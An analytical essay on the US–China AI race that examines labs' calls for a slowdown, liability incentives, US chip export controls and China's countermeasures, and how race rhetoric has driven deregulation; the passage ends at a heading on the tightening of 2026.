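Warnings about dangerous AI can be good advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at close to $1 trillion days before its June proposal. Investors may take a warning that a model is dangerously capable as a sign that it is valuable. A pause that stopped everyone at once could also preserve the leaders' advantage.

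Axios cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. If investors disagree about whether the warnings are good for business, advertising does not fully explain why Amodei makes them.

The case for sincerity is stronger for employees than for their employers. Nearly a quarter of the petition's first-day signatories, 267 people, were anonymous, so they gained no publicity by signing. In September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic because he believed that both Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but thought the company was trying its best.

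The petition's careful wording helped to attract signatories, but companies could endorse it without changing their plans, since it committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, complained that the text played down the danger.

Lobbying is a better test, because a company trapped in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. In his September essay, Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards that third-party auditors could enforce. The same week, the New York assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

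Bores sponsored one of the state safety laws, so he has a stake in the argument. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those bills or wanted a single national law, and it says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Still, if Bores is right, the company resisted the kind of rule its chief scientist says the industry needs, and its general statements in favour of regulation are weak evidence of what it would accept.

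### How liability changes the payoffs

Lawsuits can also make rushing more expensive. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its support for slowing down. California's suit did not cause OpenAI's pause, which came months earlier, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

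The simplified two-player race described earlier shows how liability could work. Being first is worth 10, a developer that accelerates alone has a 0.8 chance of winning, and a reckless winner causes harm of 3 to each side. Suppose a court also makes the reckless winner pay a penalty. The table gives one developer's expected payoff from staying cautious, then from accelerating.

| Penalty | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates | Best choice |
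|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 5.6 | −0.4 or 2 | Accelerate |
| 1 | 5 or 4.8 | −0.4 or 1.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 5 | 5 or 1.6 | −0.4 or −0.5 | Stay cautious |

A penalty above 0.75 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and one above 4.8 makes caution the best choice whatever the rival does. Without a penalty, the harm to each side would have to exceed 15 to have the same effect. Liability is more efficient because only the developer that causes the harm pays, so a cautious developer has less to lose by letting its rival rush ahead.

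The penalty matters only if the developer expects a court to impose it and expects to be able to pay. That is plausible for a break-in at another company, but much less so for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds everything the developer owns, which is the case where free-riding should be worst. Liability could also discourage developers from being open about accidents, because a frank public account gives plaintiffs evidence. If developers disclosed less, their rivals would find it harder to tell who was being careful.

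## Are chip controls and other forms of denial preventive acts?

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Such denial can have a preventive motive even though it is not an attack. The first chip rules fit the preventive explanation fairly well, and so does the newest, from November 2026. In between, President Trump's administration let China buy better chips in return for money and other concessions, which makes little sense if the government feared China's future power.

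### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A government that tries to maximise its lead is trying to limit its rival's future strength, whatever the rival does with its chips today.

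The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, gave more specific reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was already using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. Those uses would be a reason for controls even if China weren't growing stronger. But the bureau also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

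The rule covered sales of chips and chip-making equipment to all of China. The limits on equipment look preventive, because equipment matters most in later years, when China could otherwise make its own chips. But BIS justified the rule's breadth by arguing that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which products will end up in weapons. We therefore can't use the rule's text to distinguish fear of China's future power from concern about its present weapons. Sullivan's speech is better evidence of fear about the future.

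According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the first rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best chips with the same computing power but slower connections, which fell below this threshold. In October 2023, a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the connection test. BIS now relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the bureau aimed to close loopholes and restrict China's ability to buy or make chips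 "critical for military advantage".

The table shows the most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese customers could legally buy at different times, with each chip's TPP calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| From | Chip | TPP | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | H800 | About 15,800 | Slower connections than the H100 sold elsewhere |
| Early 2024 | H20 | About 2,400 | Complies with the 2023 rule |
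| April 2025 | None | | H20 now needs a licence |
| July 2025 | H20 | About 2,400 | Licence required; from August, 15% of revenue to the government |
| January 2026 | H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case licences and a 25% tariff |

By this measure, in January 2026 the US government restored the access to chips that it had taken from China in 2023. American companies were by then using chips more than twice as powerful, so China was still behind.

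The Biden administration widened the controls twice more before leaving office. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* restricted more chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips at high speed. The memory restriction applied to bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The bureau said it wanted to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for future weapons and AI, which is a preventive aim.

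The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes its worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and its new controls on closed model weights, the unpublished numbers a model learns in training. The weights controls applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

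Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The new administration was thus unwilling to accept their anger, one consequence of tighter denial. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months to arrive.

### The H20 and the magnets

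In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later said that officials had thought the H20 was "a pretty powerful chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025).

In July the administration changed its mind. Lutnick said the H20 had become only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and was comparable to the best from China's Huawei. He also wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. According to The Japan Times, he said the decision was put "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed from China.

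The two governments had spent that spring withholding goods from each other. Lutnick told CNBC, in an interview quoted by CNN, that China had slowed its magnet deliveries and "we put on our countermeasures". Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had suspended some sales of technology for jet engines and semiconductors. In an interview reported by Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025), Lutnick said that once the rare earths arrived, "we'll take down our countermeasures". A government that imposes controls in a trade dispute and lifts them when the other side delivers is using them as bargaining tools, so they are little evidence of whether it fears the other side's future strength.

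China's Commerce Ministry disputed Lutnick's account of the H20, saying that Washington had taken the initiative to approve the sales, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, since Lutnick could present the chips as given in exchange for something valuable, and Beijing would not want to look as if it had made a concession to get them.

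Lutnick's argument about addiction could also serve a preventive aim. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei earns less and improves more slowly, and Washington can still cut off supplies in a crisis. On that view, selling China a mediocre chip weakens its future position more than refusing to sell it. The argument works only if the chip is too weak to help China much in the meantime, which became much harder to claim once the H200 was on offer.

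### Selling the H200 for a quarter of the price

Trump said he would allow H200 sales after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for looser rules.

In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers do. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. BIS was still concerned with relative power, but it had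 returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected.

The government also collects a share of the money through an import tariff, probably because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy applies only to chips exported from the United States after tests by an American laboratory, so the chips have to enter the country first. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff falls on imported chips that are not intended for use in the United States, and National Law Review adds that the importer gets no refund when they leave again.

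Selling controlled chips for revenue fits the preventive explanation badly, because a chip strengthens its buyer for years while the United States collects the duty only once. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 25% duty on those sales would raise $600 million, or $2.4 billion a year if sales continued at that pace. For a rough comparison, suppose the two countries are competing over benefits worth $1 trillion a year. At the discount rate used in the earlier example of preventive war, the benefits from next year onwards are worth $9 trillion today. The duties would then be worth collecting only if a year's sales lowered America's chance of winning those benefits by less than 0.03 percentage points. Counting all $9.6 billion of annual sales as an American gain raises that limit to only about 0.1 points.

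The $1 trillion figure is an assumption, but a decisive advantage would be worth far more. Officials who accepted these terms either thought the chips would barely affect the balance of power or were weighing something else, such as the truce with China or Nvidia's interests.

### Closing the rental gap

Chinese companies could also rent American chips. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a company from another country could put the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and sell computing time to Chinese customers. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built such a business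 with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

BIS moved to stop this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model behind R1, so the limit is little more than a third of what a leading Chinese model needed two years earlier.

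In this rule, BIS states an aim much closer to the preventive explanation, which is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. It mentions military uses, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but it restricts the training itself, whoever the customer is. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because they pose less of a threat. A government that only wanted to hurt Chinese business would have had no reason to exempt them.

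The administration also accepted some drawbacks. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the rule came out in the week of Trump's planned visit and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. The timing alone doesn't prove that the administration was willing to accept drawbacks to impose the rule, because a new control could also have been useful in the talks.

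The rule is milder than it sounds. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. American companies can avoid the new licence requirement in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. This exemption could help American cloud providers win customers from Asian competitors.

A scandal partly explains the rule's timing. Huang had resigned days earlier, after allegations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom TechSpot describes as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had already been pushing for action for months while Commerce stood in the way.

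*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the BIS press release, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an unusual disclosure. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Chinese commentators also say that US officials wanted tighter controls well before the scandal. Experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, consider Huang's troubles a pretext. Since Bessent and his Chinese critics agree on this point, the scandal probably explains why the rule appeared that week better than why officials wanted it.

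Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the sales still had US approval. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that the company's China sales were under heightened scrutiny. Either the restrictions or the scrutiny could explain a commercial decision to stop selling, so the halt is weak evidence about Washington's motives.

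American policy was also inconsistent. According to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), records show approvals of more than 879,000 AI chips for China. A supplier can cut off access to rented chips in a crisis, but not to chips already in a Chinese data centre, so a government consistently aiming at prevention would have restricted sales more than rentals.

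### Did pressure rise as the gap closed?

If chip controls stem from a leader's fear of losing its lead, they should tighten as the rival catches up. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* measured the gap with a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The H20 ban came two months later, as the preventive explanation predicts. But the administration lifted the ban in July and approved the H200 the following January, without any sign that China had fallen back.

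The size of the gap in late 2026 depends on how one measures it. Senators who asked for tighter controls on 12 November cited estimates of six to nine months, EconoTimes reports. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a larger gap in cybersecurity. Comparisons of public models leave out those that American developers have not released, so the true gap may be wider.

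Changes in American policy have followed trade talks more closely than the gap with China in AI. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Six weeks later, after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change. Washington had traded away some of its controls without getting any verified limit on Chinese AI, which a government acting on preventive fear should have asked for.

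The record varies as much between officials as between years, so there may be no single American motive. Lutnick treated chips as goods to trade, while Bessent and the National Security Council pushed through the November rule over resistance from Lutnick's department.

### Have the controls held China back?

Smugglers have weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Megaspeed case is unresolved. The Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion of chips in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry.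 In its public statement, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes.

China's own output of AI chips was small when the controls were tightest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS and had an interest in saying that the policy worked, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That figure is of the same order of magnitude as the estimate for smuggling, which suggests that the illegal trade mattered a lot. Later in 2025, press reports said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said that the main limit on Huawei's production was the supply of high-bandwidth memory. BIS had restricted sales of that memory in December 2024.

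Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The obstacle was real, and he had little to gain at the time from exaggerating it.

By late 2026 the obstacle was mainly to training. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Global Times, thought that China's existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months, and that Chinese chips could already handle many of the tasks in running a finished model. Training the next generation of models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to play down the damage, so its admission that training would be harder is more credible than its optimism about current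 operations and running finished models.

None of this shows how large the gap would be without controls. Chinese models stayed within months of American ones even though their makers had far fewer good chips, which could mean that the controls did little or that they stopped China from catching up. Scarcity also gave DeepSeek a reason to find cheaper training methods, and it published them. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei too, so some of the harm to the United States may come years later, if Huawei becomes a stronger competitor to Nvidia.

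### China's countermeasures

China has also used denial, by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023 it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States announced its memory and equipment controls, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to part-owned companies, and ten days later China announced broad new restrictions on rare earths. China suspended these restrictions for a year when the United States suspended its rule on part-owned companies.

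China responded quickly with these mineral restrictions and was willing to trade them away, which suggests that it was retaliating and bargaining. The minerals go into cars and weapons as well as computers, so restricting them was an imprecise way to slow American AI. The restrictions still matter to the preventive explanation because a president who wants to limit China's chips now has to consider whether American factories will run short of magnets.

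China's limits on its own chip purchases are harder to explain. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying the chip. When the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, the Chinese government withheld permission for large imports. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Huawei had planned to make roughly the same number of its less powerful 910C chips in the whole year. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

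Beijing accepted slower progress to reduce its dependence on American technology. A country sprinting towards superintelligence would have taken every chip it could get, so the decision supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is in such a sprint. It also suggests that China sees dependence much as Lutnick does, as a weakness that Washington could exploit later.

Washington has given China reason to doubt the supply of American chips. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Commerce Ministry research institute, told Global Times, speaking of US export controls, that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". This is a small-scale commitment problem. Both countries could gain from chip sales, but America can't convince China that the supply will last, so China spends money to do without them.

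### Denial by companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operated. It already refused customers inside China, as did OpenAI. Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to share data with its security services, and that they could use Claude to help build competing AI. Amodei later wrote that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, a substantial sum for a company whose annual revenue was running at about $5 billion when it announced the ban.

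Developers also accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that had most alarmed US policymakers. Outsiders can't check the figures, because only Anthropic has the account records.

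If distillation works well, chip controls protect the American lead less than they seem to, because a developer with few chips can train on the outputs of someone else's model. Anthropic argued instead that the controls were working better than people thought, because apparent Chinese progress depended partly on copying, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips anyway. Both arguments could be partly right, but Anthropic already favoured the controls and so had a reason to choose the argument that supports them.

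Companies block American competitors too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Companies ordinarily try to stop competitors from learning from their products, whatever country the competitors are in. The ban on Chinese-owned customers went further, because it covered companies that had no AI models of their own and would have paid to use Claude.

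Amodei has also made the preventive case for chip controls more openly than most officials. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that keeping China from getting millions of chips might give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. With those chips, he argued, China would have powerful AI as well as the United States, and might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

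Anthropic benefits from the chip controls it lobbies for, since Chinese developers' cheap models compete with Claude around the world. Other companies' positions match their interests just as closely. Nvidia, which sells chips, lobbied against the controls. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy chips, supported a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore weaker evidence of fear than its decision to give up revenue.

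## What has the language of winning the race led governments to do?

Companies that disagree about chip controls still agree that America must beat China in AI. American officials also disagree about what winning requires. They have spoken of a race both when repealing safety rules and when restricting exports, and they continued to in 2026 as they began to hold back new American models.

### What American officials mean by winning

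Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the proposal in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) as an example of rhetoric that has moved towards a race, though they do not think that a race to AGI is under way.

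The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". According to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". The preventive explanation starts from the same concern. The administration used it to support removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. It also used it to support export controls, which it treated as an essential tool against foreign adversaries, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

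US officials have disagreed about what winning the race means. Transformer reports that important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On that view, a government has good reason to deny its rival chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. A government that wants market share has reason to sell chips abroad and avoid delaying products at home, but much less reason to fear a sudden and permanent defeat.

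Trump has spoken of winning the AI race without saying what the winner would gain. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and soon afterwards on a "sick conspiracy", according to *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (CNA, 2026).

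Sacks answered the companies differently, telling them that they could slow down by themselves and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. If any slowdown would hand victory to China, a voluntary one would be as harmful as a compulsory one. Sacks may only have been challenging the companies to prove they meant what they said, but his reply suggests that he objected more to government rules than to slowing down.

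### What Chinese officials say

Xi Jinping also talks about AI in competitive terms. In 2018 he told the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, that China should occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites these speeches as evidence that Beijing also sees a zero-sum contest. But Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in 2025 too, and a government that had lost access to American chips would want its own even if it were not racing.

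Chinese diplomats more often describe China as the target of another country's race. At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused an unnamed developed country of pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing the progress of others.

China's economic plans use less dramatic language. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. The March 2026 five-year plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so a translated speech can sound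 more ambitious than the original.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They say it isn't obviously talking or behaving like a country trying to build superintelligence first, and they see none of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Their judgement covers only what Beijing does in public.

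Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly calls the story in significant respects "a fiction" and says the real race is among mostly American companies. If that is right, competition between firms explains more of the danger than competition between states.

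Some of the people who tell the story have gained from it. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company with a $249 million defence contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

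The Transformer article's author wrote the underlying research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer's main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's policy of containing China, as the article discloses. A claim is not false just because someone profits from it.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains that those who favour racing usually claim China would race whatever America did, so diplomacy would only waste time. They have some evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and their models are only months behind American ones. Outsiders also can't see what Chinese leaders discuss in private.

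Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap could mean Chinese companies care less about AGI, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes their different priorities partly to industry constraints, one of which is American chip controls. American policy may therefore partly explain the restraint that sceptics see in China. But a chip shortage can't explain why Beijing kept out H200 chips that Washington had approved. On balance, the evidence favours Rendall and colleagues' view of the Chinese state, but we can infer little from it about what the state would do if its leaders changed their minds.

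American talk of a race could help change China's approach to AI. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes an essay collection whose contributors warn that the idea of an arms race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the American plan came out, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. This is only one person's account, but it describes how a mistaken belief about a race could help start one.

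### Relaxing the rules at home

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the main federal safety duty on developers, requiring them to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Most of the order applied to government agencies, as AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes. Biden's staff also used the language of leadership, writing in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that the order would ensure America "leads the way" in both seizing AI's promise and managing its risks.

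Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. His administration said the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. Sacks argued that DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, and the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, where it complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas". Sacks was defending a decision Republicans had already made for other reasons.

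Opponents of state AI laws cited the race more directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later.

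In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz had argued that America should beat China by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a lobbyist who said that a state-by-state system would slow America down in its race with China, and it quotes advertisements with the same message. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also proposed that Congress override those laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted the proposal.

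These efforts fit one form of corner-cutting, in which a country gives up safety rules to keep its lead. However, companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws even if China had no AI industry, and Google asked the government for one in its submission. Many Republicans also dislike regulation in general. The near-unanimous Senate vote shows that appealing to the race was not enough to pass an unpopular measure.

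Europe and China have loosened rules too, though these changes are less connected to catastrophic risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months in most cases. It wanted to make European companies more competitive, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The proposal left in place the existing duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

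China's internet regulator dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, and Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign ones. But the regulator relaxed the rules less where the Communist Party's authority was at stake, keeping security assessments and strict controls on political content.

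The American government has also refused to negotiate common rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Kratsios's speech as a rejection of global governance. A state in a prisoner's dilemma should want rules that also bind its rival. The refusal makes more sense if officials thought they were winning, distrusted any possible agreement or considered the danger small.

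### Would fewer rules help America win?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects three assumptions behind the case for giving up rules to win the AI race: that a lead gained through speed will last, that the rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed improves national security by more than the lost oversight harms it. Its main reason is that AI capabilities spread between countries within months. That argument is weaker if one country's AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes decisive.

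Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a case for safety that a politician intent on winning could accept. He compares reaching advanced AI to a sprint and using it to the marathon that follows. Accidents take away some of the benefits each year, so a country that manages accidents well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first.

For example, suppose AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year. The first country to get it loses 40 a year to accidents, while a more careful country gets it two years later and loses only 20. The first country gains a net 60 a year and the second 80, so the careful country catches up eight years after the first one's start. If the first country lost only 25 a year, catching up would take 32 years. The argument therefore depends on careless use causing much greater losses than careful use, and on the second country remaining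 free to keep developing and using AI. Anyone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower the rest has little reason to accept it.

### The tightening of 2026

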